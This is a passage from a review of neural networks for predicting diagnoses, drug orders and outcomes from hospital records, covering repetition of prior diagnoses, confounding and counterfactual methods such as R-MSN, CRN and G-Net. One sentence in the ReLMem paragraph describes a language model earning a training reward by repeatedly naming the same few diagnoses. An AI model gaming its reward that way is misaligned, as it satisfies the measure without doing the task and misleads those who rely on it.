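|---|---|---|
| RETAIN (RNN) | 38.7% | 16.4% |
| StageNet (LSTM) | 35.7% | 20.4% |
| TRANS (transformer) | 38.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 47.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B guided by RETAIN | 49.7% | 23.6% |

Precision normally falls as a list gets longer, but these scores rise (RETAIN's overall score is 45.6% for a list of 20). Each score is apparently the number of correct predictions divided by the length of the list or the number of diagnoses to be found, whichever is smaller. If so, a perfect list would score 100% in both columns, and having fewer new diagnoses to find does not fully explain the drop.

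The score fell by more than half for RETAIN and the transformer and by over 40% for StageNet. StageNet had the lowest overall score of the three but the highest for new diagnoses, so choosing a network by overall score would have meant picking the wrong one for detecting new disease. The language model beat all three networks on the usual score while finding almost none of the new diagnoses, so a model can win the usual comparison just by repeating earlier diagnoses. Larger language models may do better.

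The absolute scores are low partly because Zhang and colleagues used only 5% of the training data, or about 190 patients. The networks also learned to predict all diagnoses, so they ranked recurring ones highest, which can leave less room for new ones. On MIMIC-IV, where 5% is nearly 2,800 patients, the three networks scored only 13% to 14% for new diagnoses, but they had to choose among 842 categories there.

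The last row of the table shows how an RNN can still be useful as a component. RETAIN first ranks all the categories, and a language model then reorders the top candidates using the patient's history. For each candidate that is new to the patient, the prompt also includes the past diagnosis that most often occurs in the same patients as the candidate, based on a count of patients who have both. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of each step in a version that replaced RETAIN with another network. Precision for new diagnoses rose from 2.8% to 12.1% with the candidate list, to 14.3% when the patient's history was also sorted by relevance, and to 24.4% when the paired diagnoses were added.

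The gap also appears when researchers score one disease at a time. *TransformEHR* (2023), which describes a transformer, reports AUROCs separately for patients with and without an earlier record of the same disease. For type 2 diabetes, the AUROC was 0.857 for recurrences and 0.818 for new cases. For sleep apnoea, it was 0.823 and 0.747. The AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 lower for new cases in all ten common diseases compared. This drop looks smaller than the fall in precision because an AUROC only compares pairs of patients. A network can usually rank a patient who will develop a disease above one who won't and still put few new diagnoses in a list of ten.

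The next visit is also an awkward target to predict. In *Extending BEHRT to UK Biobank* (2026), a transformer's AUROC was 0.837 for the next visit, 0.945 for the next six months, 0.924 for a year and 0.867 for five years. A likely reason for the lower next-visit score is that whether a doctor codes a known condition at a particular visit is partly chance, whereas six months may include several visits at which it could be coded. A hospital that wants to know what a patient will develop should probably predict over a period rather than for a single visit.

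### Short histories

Much of this research uses MIMIC-III, whose records are too short to test whether a network can use a long patient history. *Patient trajectory prediction in the Mimic-III dataset, challenges and pitfalls* (Rodrigues-Jr, Brandoli and colleagues, 2019) reports that 38,983 of the 46,520 patients in MIMIC-III have only one admission, so they have no next admission to predict. Removing unusable records left 7,483 patients with 19,911 admissions, an average of fewer than three each, compared with 55 visits per patient in *Doctor AI*.

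Rodrigues-Jr and colleagues merged the diagnoses into 271 categories and trained seven kinds of network with the same settings. An ordinary network without recurrence reached a recall@30 of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for both the LSTM and *Doctor AI*'s own code, and 0.73 for the GRU. At recall@10, the ordinary network scored 0.46 and the GRU 0.45. Rodrigues-Jr and colleagues attribute the small differences to the many patients who have only two admissions. For these patients, the network predicts the second admission from the first, so its hidden state has nothing earlier to carry forward.

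Using two recurrent networks, one reading the admissions forwards and the other backwards, then improved recall@30 to 0.76. This result needs caution because the paper describes the final layer as receiving information about both past and future states. If the backward network has already read the admission that the forward one is trying to predict, part of the answer is in the input.

Short histories also make more diagnoses count as new. In the MIMIC-III data that Zhang and colleagues used, an average admission had 12.1 diagnosis categories, and 6.2 of them, about half, had not appeared before. In *Doctor AI*, at most 28% could have been new. Many of the new diagnoses in MIMIC-III are probably old illnesses that nobody had coded at this hospital, although people in intensive care do develop new problems. Hama's review notes that staff are more likely to record acute conditions than chronic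 ones at a single appointment, so a chronic illness can first appear in the record years after it began.

A longer memory doesn't always improve predictions, even when a patient has a history to draw on. *Predicting Clinical Events by Combining Static and Dynamic Information* (2016) compared GRU-based models with a simpler network that reads only a fixed number of recent visits. The simpler network was better at predicting which laboratory tests, results and drugs would come up at the next visit. The paper suggests that these events have few complex links to the distant past, so it helps to focus only on recent visits.

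Work from 2026 increasingly uses language models for this task. *ReLMem* (2026) combines a language model with a learned recurrent memory to predict every diagnosis category likely at the next hospital visit, using only completed visits. The prompt includes the number of days between visits. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds a training reward for covering different diagnoses, because a language model rewarded for one correct diagnosis per attempt can earn that reward by repeatedly naming the same few.

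### Choices that depend on each other

Networks can also predict what a clinician will do. This is difficult because clinicians make several choices together. In radiotherapy, for example, a doctor decides on both the intention (to cure or to relieve symptoms) and the type (a beam from outside the body, or brachytherapy, which places the radiation source inside it).

Suppose that half of the patients with a certain history receive curative brachytherapy and the other half receive palliative beam radiotherapy. A model that predicts the intent and the type of radiotherapy separately correctly gives each option 50%. But multiplying these probabilities gives 25% to each of the four combinations, including two that nobody received: curative beam radiotherapy and palliative brachytherapy. To avoid this error, the model needs to predict intent and type together.

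Yang, Fasching and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Clinical Decision Support System with RNN Encoding and Tensor Decoding*, built a network for this from the records of 1,245 patients with metastatic breast cancer. An LSTM condenses the patient's earlier events and treatments into 25 numbers. A separate layer condenses fixed facts, such as details of the first tumour, into 15 more. The decoder combines this patient list a with a learned list b for each intention and c for each type:

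```
score(intention j, type k) = sigmoid( sum over p, q, r of  G[p,q,r] × a[p] × b_j[q] × c_k[r] )
```

G is a table of learned weights. Each term multiplies a number for the patient, a number for the intention and a number for the type, so a combination of intention and type can score high even if neither is especially likely on its own. Intention and type each have three options, including "unknown", which makes nine combinations.

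The joint network had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.842 for a model that predicted the two choices separately and multiplied the results, and 0.587 for always predicting the usual frequencies. The gain is plausible because the two choices were strongly correlated in the data, but the test set had only about 250 patients. Yang and colleagues also report a 56% improvement in a ranking score, which is harder to interpret. By another of their measures, reaching the right answers means going about 28 places down the list, even though a list of treatment combinations for one patient would have only nine entries.

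A network can also make linked choices one at a time, using each choice as input to the next. The probability of a pair is then the probability of the first choice multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Le, Tran and Venkatesh (2018), in *Dual Control Memory Augmented Neural Networks for Treatment Recommendations*, applied this sequence-to-sequence method to MIMIC-III. One LSTM reads the patient's codes in order, and a second outputs the treatments one by one until it produces a stop symbol.

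The first LSTM has to pass on everything it has read as a fixed set of numbers, so Le and colleagues added an external memory, a table with 128 rows of 128 numbers. The first LSTM can read from and write to the table. The second can only read from it, because no new facts about the patient arrive while it produces the treatment list. The scores below are the share of predicted treatments that the patient received.

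| Model | Procedures | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.256 | 0.412 |
| Random forest | 0.276 | 0.491 |
| Sequence-to-sequence LSTM | 0.263 | 0.220 |
| The same, with attention | 0.272 | 0.224 |
| Earlier network with external memory | 0.285 | 0.577 |
| Le and colleagues' network | 0.292 | 0.598 |

Without the external memory, the LSTM got less than half as many drugs right per prediction as a random forest that ignored sequence. The drug lists averaged 11 entries and ran up to 186, even though Le and colleagues kept only the first drug of each day. Most of the improvement came from having a memory table, and the new design added 0.02.

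These scores overstate how well the network could predict treatments on a ward. Its input included the diagnosis codes of the current stay, which coders assign after the patient has left. The network therefore inferred treatments from the final diagnoses, whereas a doctor has to choose many treatments before the diagnosis is settled.

### Predicting drug orders as doctors place them

Rough, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Inpatient Medication Orders From Electronic Health Record Data*, avoided this problem by using only what was in the record before each order. Their data covered 118,364 hospital stays by 76,488 adults at the University of California San Francisco between 2012 and 2016, with just over 3 million order events. Each time a doctor ordered medication, an LSTM ranked 990 drugs by how likely the doctor was to order them within the next ten minutes. Each drug was defined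 by its ingredient and route, such as injectable morphine, but not its dose.

The LSTM read the record in steps of 12 hours. Logistic regression used the same information split into two blocks, the last 12 hours and everything before. The third method ranked drugs by how often doctors ordered them at that stage of a stay on the same hospital service. It used the service that discharged the patient, which doctors may not know at the time of the order, so this method had a small unfair advantage.

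| Method | Recall@10 | Recall@25 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 55% | 75% |
| LSTM without medication history | 52% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 49% | 69% |
| Most frequent drugs for the service and stage | 32% | 53% |

Rough and colleagues removed the medication history to check whether the LSTM was just repeating earlier prescriptions. Recall@10 fell by only three points and stayed above that of logistic regression with the full history. This test differs from scoring new drugs separately, since a network can often guess a patient's usual drugs from their diagnoses. Still, repetition seems to explain much less of the performance for medications than for diagnoses. Part of the LSTM's lead over logistic regression may come from its finer division of time.

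Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of care. The network's recall@10 was 77% in obstetrics, where 27 drugs make up 80% of orders and doctors have the least need for suggestions. It was 50% in general medicine, where 109 drugs make up the same share.

Rough and colleagues also checked whether doctors ordered the ten suggested drugs within 24 hours. Doctors ordered at least one of them in 93% of cases, but that is an easy target in a hospital where a typical stay has 19 order events. They ordered 35% of the suggested drugs overall. The test also assumes that a doctor is about to order something, so another system would have to decide when to run the network, perhaps whenever someone opens the order screen.

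One patient in the paper shows how the predictions change during a stay. The patient had a transplanted kidney and high blood pressure, and came in with what looked like a respiratory infection. At first the LSTM predicted antibiotics, fluids and pain relief. Later that evening it predicted blood pressure drugs and drugs that suppress the immune system, which transplant patients need. Two days later the patient's blood pressure rose sharply, and the injectable hydralazine that the doctors ordered was among the LSTM's top ten predictions.

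More recent comparisons on MIMIC test how well models predict the set of drugs for a whole hospital visit. Rayas and colleagues tested 14 methods, measuring overlap as the number of drugs on both the predicted and actual lists divided by the number on at least one of them. On MIMIC-III, the overlap was 0.34 for the GRU and 0.35 for the standard transformer. GRAM, a 2017 network that uses a hierarchy of medical codes, had the highest overlap, at 0.48. Replacing recurrence with a transformer therefore made little difference, and adding medical knowledge seems to have helped more.

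The MIMIC-IV results give a reason to be cautious about AUROC. The GRU and five other networks all had an overlap of 0.256 and an AUROC of 0.957. Six different designs are unlikely to match so closely unless they learned much the same thing, and the simplest explanation is that they learned a list of common drugs that hardly changes from patient to patient. The AUROC here compares drugs within each visit, so ranking common drugs above rare ones can raise it on its own, as ranking by frequency did for the pooled diagnoses in Lipton and colleagues' test.

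### Alerts for unusual orders

A hospital could use a network to flag unusual orders if the network can predict what doctors normally order. Yang and colleagues propose an alert whenever a doctor prescribes a treatment outside the network's top few suggestions. The doctor would then reconsider or write down a reason. Rough and colleagues planned to study whether their network could detect medication errors, which affect an estimated 3.8 million hospital stays a year.

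Their results suggest that a simple cut-off would produce far too many alerts. A quarter of the drugs that doctors ordered were not even in the network's top 25. The average stay had 58 drug orders, so flagging every drug outside the top 25 would raise about 15 alerts per stay. The transplant patient would have triggered two on the first evening, for a clonidine skin patch (ranked 81st) and the sedative alprazolam (ranked 256th). Nothing in the paper suggests that either was a mistake. Because the network ignores doses, this rule would also miss a tenfold overdose of a common drug.

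A more promising use may be identifying orders that need less checking. Thibault and Lebel (2019), in *An application of machine learning to assist medication order review by pharmacists*, trained a neural network on about a million orders from a Montreal hospital. It predicts the next order from the previous 30 orders, the patient's current drugs and the department. On orders from the following year, its top prediction was correct 44.4% of the time, and the correct drug was among its top 30 predictions 80.4% of the time. A simple baseline reached 4.5% and 44.1% on the same measures. The network was most accurate for newborns and for obstetric and gynaecological patients, whose orders vary less. Thibault and Lebel suggest that pharmacists could review such routine orders less extensively and spend the time saved on others.

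They also asked pharmacists to rate 20 orders, and the pharmacists agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.283 (0 is agreement at the level of chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This makes any alerts hard to evaluate, because experts don't share a clear standard for which orders are inappropriate.

### Agreement with clinicians is not correctness

All of these scores treat the clinician's decision as the right answer, so higher recall means that the network better imitates the hospital's habits, good and bad. Suppose most doctors at a hospital give antibiotics for viral infections. A network that predicts the antibiotic is scored as correct when the doctor prescribes it and as wrong when the doctor correctly withholds it. Predicting a drug that the patient needs also counts as an error if nobody orders it.

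Rough and colleagues say that their predictions are not recommendations for the best treatment. Past orders may conflict with current guidelines, and they may contain racial and gender inequities, particularly in the treatment of pain. Doctors also differ so much in what they prescribe that some of the network's errors are choices another doctor would have made. Finding out which choice helps the patient more requires a different kind of analysis that estimates the effect of the treatment.

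Imitation can still be useful, because the common practice of many doctors can be better than one committee's template. Rough and colleagues cite earlier research in which order lists learned from past decisions matched practice guidelines better than lists that hospital staff had written by hand. But a network that learns common practice cannot distinguish a careless exception from a justified one, so it gives both the same low score. Choi and colleagues similarly acknowledge in *Doctor AI* that their model imitates the average physician, and that a system that did better than average would be more useful.

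## Do they learn what treatment does, or only what clinicians do?

A network trained to predict an outcome such as death, which is a fact rather than a clinician's opinion, can still learn from what clinicians do. It predicts from a record that clinicians produced, and the patient's later course depends partly on the treatment they gave. The record therefore mixes the illness with people's reactions to it, and the network can use either. Lipton and colleagues' LSTM used the reactions when it recognised diagnoses from the pattern of measurements without their values.

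### The hour of a blood test

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how much the reactions reveal. They studied 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005. For each patient and each kind of test, they picked one result at random and predicted whether the patient would be alive three years after that year ended. One model used the result. Another used the hour and weekday of the order and the time since any previous test of the same kind. Both also used age, sex and race.

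Having a test, whatever its result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Patients who had the test were less likely to survive for 211 of these, with some of the strongest links for blood gases, and more likely to survive for 22, such as cholesterol, which doctors order at routine check-ups. Agniel and colleagues then compared how well a test's timing and its result predicted survival. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 tests in which either one improved the prediction.

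The hour of a white blood cell test can predict survival better than the result. Among patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. Doctors mostly see very sick patients at 4 a.m. Patients tested at that hour are also more often staying in the hospital, but Agniel and colleagues found that this explained only part of the difference.

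The time between tests mattered most. When the models had only one test per patient, the best single predictor was a variable from the result for 126 tests and the hour or weekday for 118. When they had two consecutive tests, the best predictor was a timing variable for 130 tests and a result variable for 68. GRU-D receives the time between tests as an input, so it can learn how closely the staff were watching a patient.

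The models were deliberately simple and used one kind of test at a time, so a network given the whole record may depend less on timing. For most tests, using both the timing and the result worked better than using either alone. Still, researchers can easily mistake hospital routine for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of intensive-care patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. At least part of the rhythm arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

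### Accuracy from clinicians' actions alone

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a network can predict from what clinicians do, without any measurements, using hospital charges, the itemised list behind a patient's bill. A charge can show that someone ordered a troponin test, which detects heart damage, but not the result. The data covered 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018.

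Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues gave a GRU up to 100 charges from the first day, along with details such as age, insurance and type of admission. They compared its results with the best that Rajkomar and colleagues had published in 2018, which were based on complete records from two hospitals.

| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, complete records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
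| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of at least seven days | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Predictions from the charges achieved 87% of the complete records' improvement over chance for death, 78% for readmission and 89% for long stays, even though the charges covered less time. The data showed only the date of each charge, so the network had half an hour of information about a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., whereas the complete records covered 24 hours.

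The two comparisons used different patients, so the gap isn't an exact measure of what test results and notes add. The charges network's inputs also contained more than the doctors' suspicions. Age and admission details alone gave much of the accuracy, and many charges are for treatments that only very ill patients need. The study shows that clinicians' actions are enough to get close to the accuracy of complete records, but not that networks with complete records depend on those actions.

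A further test suggests that the charges network relied on doctors' diagnoses. A version trained only on heart-attack patients predicted their outcomes better than the version trained on all patients. The same order can mean different things in different illnesses, so it is easier to interpret once a doctor has diagnosed the patient.

If a network's predictions mostly reflect what the clinician already suspects, they add little to the decision. For example, a warning that depends on a troponin order reaches someone who has already thought of a heart attack. Such predictions can also mislead clinicians. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. The network may still predict a high risk because of the order, and the doctor may then order more tests to find out why. The predictions also depend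 on clinicians continuing to act on their own judgement. If clinicians waited for a warning before ordering the test, the network would not have the order that the warning depends on.

The same predictions can help people who don't know the patient, such as an administrator planning beds and staff. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also suggest comparing a network that uses clinicians' actions with one that uses only the scan. If a doctor's actions after a lung scan imply low risk but the image model predicts high risk, someone should look at the scan again. They propose their own scores as the minimum to beat for a model meant to guide individual decisions.

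### Why a forecast is not advice

An accurate risk doesn't tell a doctor which treatment would lower it. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same disease, 200 of them severely. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones:

| Group | Patients | Expected deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 160 | 48 | 30% |
| Severe, untreated | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 80 | 3.2 | 4% |
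| Mild, untreated | 720 | 36 | 5% |
| All treated | 240 | 51.2 | 21% |
| All untreated | 760 | 52 | 7% |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, yet treated patients die three times as often as untreated ones because most of them were severely ill to begin with. A network given data on the drug but not on severity learns to predict a higher risk of death for patients who receive the drug. The forecast is correct, since those patients are more likely to die. But a doctor who took it as advice would stop the drug, and more patients would die as a result.

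Adding severity to the record improves the forecast, but doctors still can't use it to choose a treatment. The network would then predict a 32% risk for a severe patient, which is the average across the 80% who receive the drug and the 20% who don't. A doctor who is considering withholding the drug needs to know the risk without it, which is 40%.

Statisticians can estimate the drug's effect by weighting each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. The 160 treated severe patients count as 1.25 each, or 200 in total, and the 80 treated mild patients count as 10 each, or 800 in total. The treated group now has the same mix of severe and mild patients as the whole population, and its death rate is 9.2%. The same calculation for the untreated group gives 12%. These are the death rates expected if everyone received the drug and if no one did, so the drug now correctly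 appears beneficial.

Severity is a confounder here, meaning it affects both who receives the treatment and who dies. The reweighting works because severity is the only confounder and it is in the record.

### Confounding that changes over time

Doctors choose treatments for a patient repeatedly, and each treatment changes the information they use to choose the next one. *Forecasting Treatment Responses Over Time Using Recurrent Marginal Structural Networks* (Lim, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2018) gives the example of asthma rescue drugs. These drugs quickly improve lung function, but doctors prescribe them when lung function is poor, so in a naive analysis the drugs appear to make lung function worse.

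Simply adjusting for the latest measurement doesn't solve this. Suppose a patient in intensive care receives fluids at noon to raise low blood pressure, and clinicians use the 1 p.m. pressure to decide whether to give more. If an analyst ignores the 1 p.m. pressure, the second dose looks harmful because sicker patients receive it. If the analyst compares only patients with the same 1 p.m. pressure, this hides the benefit of the first dose, which was to raise that pressure. The 1 p.m. pressure is a time-varying confounder. Earlier treatment affects it, and it affects both later treatment and the outcome.

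The epidemiologist James Robins and colleagues developed methods for this problem from 1986, and researchers usually applied them with linear or logistic regression. Three later methods use recurrent networks instead.

### Weights from a treatment-predicting network

The recurrent marginal structural network (R-MSN) by Lim and colleagues applies the reweighting from the drug example at every step:

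```
weight = product over steps n of
         P(treatment n | earlier treatments) / P(treatment n | whole history)
```

One LSTM estimates the probability in the numerator of the weight, and another estimates the one in the denominator. The denominator corresponds to the 80% and 10% in the example, and the numerator keeps the weights from becoming too large. Two more LSTMs make the forecast. The first reads the patient's history, and the second takes a planned series of treatments and predicts the outcome after each step. During training, each patient's prediction errors count in proportion to that patient's weight.

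Nobody can observe how a real patient would have fared on a different treatment, so Lim and colleagues tested the network on simulated lung tumours. Each tumour grows from day to day, and chemotherapy and radiotherapy shrink it. A constant called γ sets how much more likely larger tumours are to be treated. At γ = 10, a patient whose tumour has averaged 10 cm across receives each treatment with a probability of 94%, compared with 6% for a 3 cm tumour. At γ = 0, both probabilities are 50%.

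They trained on 10,000 simulated patients at γ = 10 and tested on new patients, some of whom received treatment at random. The table gives the typical error in tumour volume as a share of the largest possible volume, 1,150 cm³:

| Method | γ = 10, 1 day ahead | γ = 10, 5 days ahead | Random treatment, 1 day ahead | Random treatment, 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting with regression | 1.67% | 4.09% | 4.84% | 5.84% |
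| R-MSN | 1.02% | 2.46% | 0.92% | 1.14% |

When treatment no longer followed the pattern in the training data, the regression method did much worse and R-MSN did slightly better. R-MSN's treatment-predicting LSTMs accounted for most of this difference. When the weights came from logistic regression instead, the same forecasting network had an error of about 4.3% one day ahead under random treatment.

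The method's weakness is that the weights multiply across visits. In the drug example, a mild patient who received the drug at three visits in a row, each time with a probability of 10%, would count as 1,000 patients under the simple weights. A few such patients can dominate the training. Lim and colleagues cap the most extreme 1% of weights at each end, but *CAETC* (2026) still lists unstable estimates as a problem of R-MSN.

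### A state that hides the treatment

Bica, Jordon and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations*, avoid weights altogether. Their counterfactual recurrent network (CRN) uses an LSTM to summarise the patient's history and attaches two smaller networks to the summary. One predicts the outcome, and the other guesses which treatment the patient is receiving. The LSTM learns to make the first succeed and the second fail:

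```
loss = outcome error − λ × treatment-guessing error
```

The guessing network meanwhile learns to guess better, so the two parts compete. If the summary contains no information about which treatment a patient received, it has the same distribution for patients on every treatment, as it would in a randomised trial.

Bica and colleagues used the same tumour simulation but generated the outcome of every possible treatment for each test patient. At γ = 10, CRN's error one day ahead was 48% lower than with λ set to zero. It was about 17% lower than R-MSN's when γ was above 6. With no confounding, all the networks had errors of about 0.6%.

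In choosing between chemotherapy and radiotherapy, where guessing would be right half the time, CRN picked the better treatment at γ = 5 for 83% of patients when looking three days ahead and 71% when looking seven days ahead. R-MSN did so for 75% and 69%. CRN made mistakes even though the simulation records every confounder.

In the drug example, severity predicts the treatment, so if CRN removed every clue to the treatment from its summary, it would remove severity too. A network that predicts deaths from that summary and the treatment would learn the misleading 21% and 7% again. The setting λ controls the balance between removing these clues and keeping what the outcome prediction needs, but real records don't show which value gives the right treatment effects.

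### Simulating one step at a time

Li, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *G-Net*, use recurrent networks to simulate the patient's future. The network learns to predict the next measurements from the history and treatments so far, and the simulation then repeats four steps:

```
1. Apply the treatment rule to the patient's history.
2. Predict the next measurements.
3. Add a random error, drawn from the network's past errors.
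4. Add the result to the history and return to step 1.
```

Li and colleagues ran the G-Net simulation 100 times per patient and averaged the results. In G-Net, the treatment can respond to the simulated patient, for example with a rule to give a litre of fluid whenever blood pressure falls below 65. R-MSN can only evaluate a plan fixed in advance, such as a litre every hour for three hours. However, G-Net has to predict every measurement that matters, and an error at one step carries over into the next. R-MSN avoids this by forecasting from the planned treatments alone.

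The test used a simulator of the heart and blood vessels, with 18 variables over 64 time steps. The networks were trained on patients under usual care, then predicted the last 30 or so steps for new patients whose treatment rule changed halfway. Versions with LSTMs were more accurate than a linear one, and the best version estimated the average effect of switching rules close to its true value. But predictions for individuals were overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time did so less often, partly because the predictions didn't account for uncertainty in the network's weights.

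### What later tests found

Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes*, argue that all three methods are limited by their LSTMs, which struggle to connect events far apart in a record. Their network uses separate transformers for measurements, treatments and outcomes. Like CRN, it learns a summary of the record that hides which treatment the patient received. They report lower errors than the recurrent methods and conclude that both the transformers and hiding the treatment were necessary.

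Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*, instead found no clear benefit from hiding the treatment. They compared CRN and the Causal Transformer with and without it, predicting up to five steps ahead on simulated tumours. At γ = 1 and 3, both versions performed about the same. At γ = 10, the versions without hiding were usually better, and those with it varied much more from one training run to the next. Hiding the treatment also did not help on data that combined real intensive-care measurements from MIMIC-III with simulated treatments and outcomes.

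R-MSN and G-Net did poorly in these tests when confounding was weak, but at γ = 10 they were more accurate and more stable than the methods that hide the treatment. Performance under strong confounding matters most, because an ordinary network does well enough when confounding is weak. The 48% gain that Bica and colleagues reported was for predictions one day ahead, so it may not hold for longer plans.

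The recurrent methods are still used as baselines. *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) compares its new model with R-MSN and G-Net.

*CLARITY* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a transformer-based model that predicts how a cancer will develop under different treatments. A language model proposes treatments, and CLARITY predicts the patient's state and risk of death after each. It was trained on real patients' survival and on scans taken before and after the treatments they received. Predicting these outcomes accurately does not establish what another treatment would have done. The model could make the same mistake as in the drug example if its inputs leave out some of the doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment.

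### What the record leaves out

R-MSN, CRN, G-Net and the Causal Transformer all depend on the record containing everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome. They also need doctors to have sometimes given each treatment to each kind of patient. Researchers can partly check the second condition by counting how many patients of each kind received each treatment, but they cannot confirm the first from the data.

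In the drug example, if the record omits severity, it shows only about 51 deaths among 240 treated patients and 52 among 760 untreated patients. A harmful drug that doctors gave at random could produce the same totals. Weighting, hiding the treatment and simulation would all use these totals, so none of them could show whether the drug helps or harms.

Simulations satisfy the assumption by design. In the tumour tests, treatment depends only on the tumour's size, which the network receives as input. Li and colleagues likewise gave G-Net every variable that influenced treatment. These tests therefore show how well a network corrects for confounders in the record, but not how often real records contain them all. The low survival after a normal blood count at 4 a.m. is a reason to doubt that they do. The doctor may have ordered the test because the patient looked grey or a nurse was worried,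 and the only sign of this in the record may be the time of the order.

Supporters reply that there is often no other evidence. Bica and colleagues point out that clinical trials are expensive, enrol few patients and have narrow entry criteria. Melnychuk and colleagues add that some would be unethical. This is a good reason to make the estimates, but an estimate with the wrong sign could do more harm than no estimate. Researchers could check a network against a completed trial in similar patients, though only for the treatments that the trial compared.

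Another response is to infer the missing confounders. *Time Series Deconfounder* (2019) looks for patterns in how doctors give several treatments together, since an unrecorded confounder that influences more than one of them should show up in those patterns. It then adds its estimate of that confounder to the inputs of a method such as R-MSN. This weakens the assumption that every confounder is recorded but doesn't remove it, because a hidden confounder that affects only one treatment leaves no such pattern.

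## How accurate are they on specific outcomes, and do simpler or newer models do as well?

An accurate forecast that comes early enough can help staff decide which patients to check first, even if it cannot guide the choice of treatment. Three studies from 2018 to 2020 are the best-known evidence that neural networks can make such forecasts for deaths, readmissions and kidney injury. All three reported high accuracy, but it is less clear how much of that accuracy came from reading the patient's record in sequence.

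### Death, readmission and long stays

*Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018) used data from 216,221 hospital stays by 114,003 adults at two American university hospitals. The researchers, most of them at Google, gave their models the entire record up to the moment of prediction, in chronological order, rather than a selection of variables. At one of the hospitals, this included free-text notes. An average patient already had 137,882 items of data on admission.

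The researchers trained separate models for each hospital and tested them on a random tenth of the patients. For comparison, they built logistic regressions similar to the risk scores that hospitals use. The one that predicted death used 28 variables, such as blood pressure and common laboratory results.

| Outcome and time of prediction | Hospital A, deep learning | Hospital A, simple score | Hospital B, deep learning | Hospital B, simple score |
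|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital, 24 hours after admission | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days, at discharge | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Stay of at least seven days, 24 hours after admission | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

These figures are AUROCs. In terms of alarms, staff would have to check 7.4 patients for each one who died to catch 80% of the deaths at hospital A, compared with 14.3 using the simple score. About 14% of alarms would be correct (the PPV) instead of 7%, so most would still be false.

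The deep-learning models had far more information than the simple score, so their lead in the table could come from the extra data, a better way of using it, or both. The study's supplement also reports a logistic regression that used a much fuller set of variables from the record than the simple score did. Its AUROC was within a few hundredths of the deep-learning models' on all three outcomes, so most of their lead in the table came from the extra data. Rajkomar and Oren (2018) compared the models only with the simpler scores when they announced the results on Google's research blog, in *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records*.

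The results also don't show what recurrence contributed, because each prediction was the average of three models. One was an LSTM. Another had no recurrence and used attention to weight each item by its content and age. The third combined thousands of yes-or-no rules, such as whether a laboratory value had exceeded a threshold within a certain period. The study's preprint, *Scalable and accurate deep learning for electronic health records*, reports that automated tuning of these models took more than 201,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 23 years on a single processor. Few models in this field, and almost no baselines, are tuned this extensively.

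The same models inferred each patient's billing diagnoses at discharge, choosing from 14,025 possible codes, with an AUROC of 0.90 but an F-score of only about 0.40. Rajkomar and Oren stress that the model picks up signals from the treatments and notes and does not diagnose anyone.

### Kidney injury two days ahead

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors recognise by rising creatinine or falling urine output. Recurrent networks are suited to predicting it because the risk can change within hours and an early warning gives staff time to adjust fluids or stop harmful drugs.

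Tomašev and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published the largest early study in 2019. It covered 703,782 adults treated at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities and used an RNN to update each patient's risk of kidney injury from six-hourly data. The review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?* reports an AUROC of 0.934 for predicting injury within 24 hours, 0.921 within 48 hours and 0.914 within 72 hours.

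With a lead time of up to 48 hours, the network caught 55.8% of all episodes and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis. It raised two false alerts for every true one, a PPV of about one third. A model with an AUROC above 0.9 can therefore miss almost half the episodes, because the number it catches depends on how many false alerts staff will tolerate. The missed episodes were mostly milder ones, which makes the network more useful than if it had missed severe ones just as often.

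Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks*, used data from patients who had stayed more than 48 hours in two Korean hospitals. One RNN predicted kidney injury within seven days, and a second predicted how creatinine would change over the next 72 hours. The review *Machine learning for acute kidney injury* gives the first network's AUROC as 0.88 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.84 at the other. Both scores were higher than those of XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method that builds many small decision trees in turn, each correcting the errors of those before it.

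*Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) reports that several newer models have exceeded an AUROC of 0.90 where they were developed, but most have not been tested under realistic conditions of use.

### The comparison with physicians

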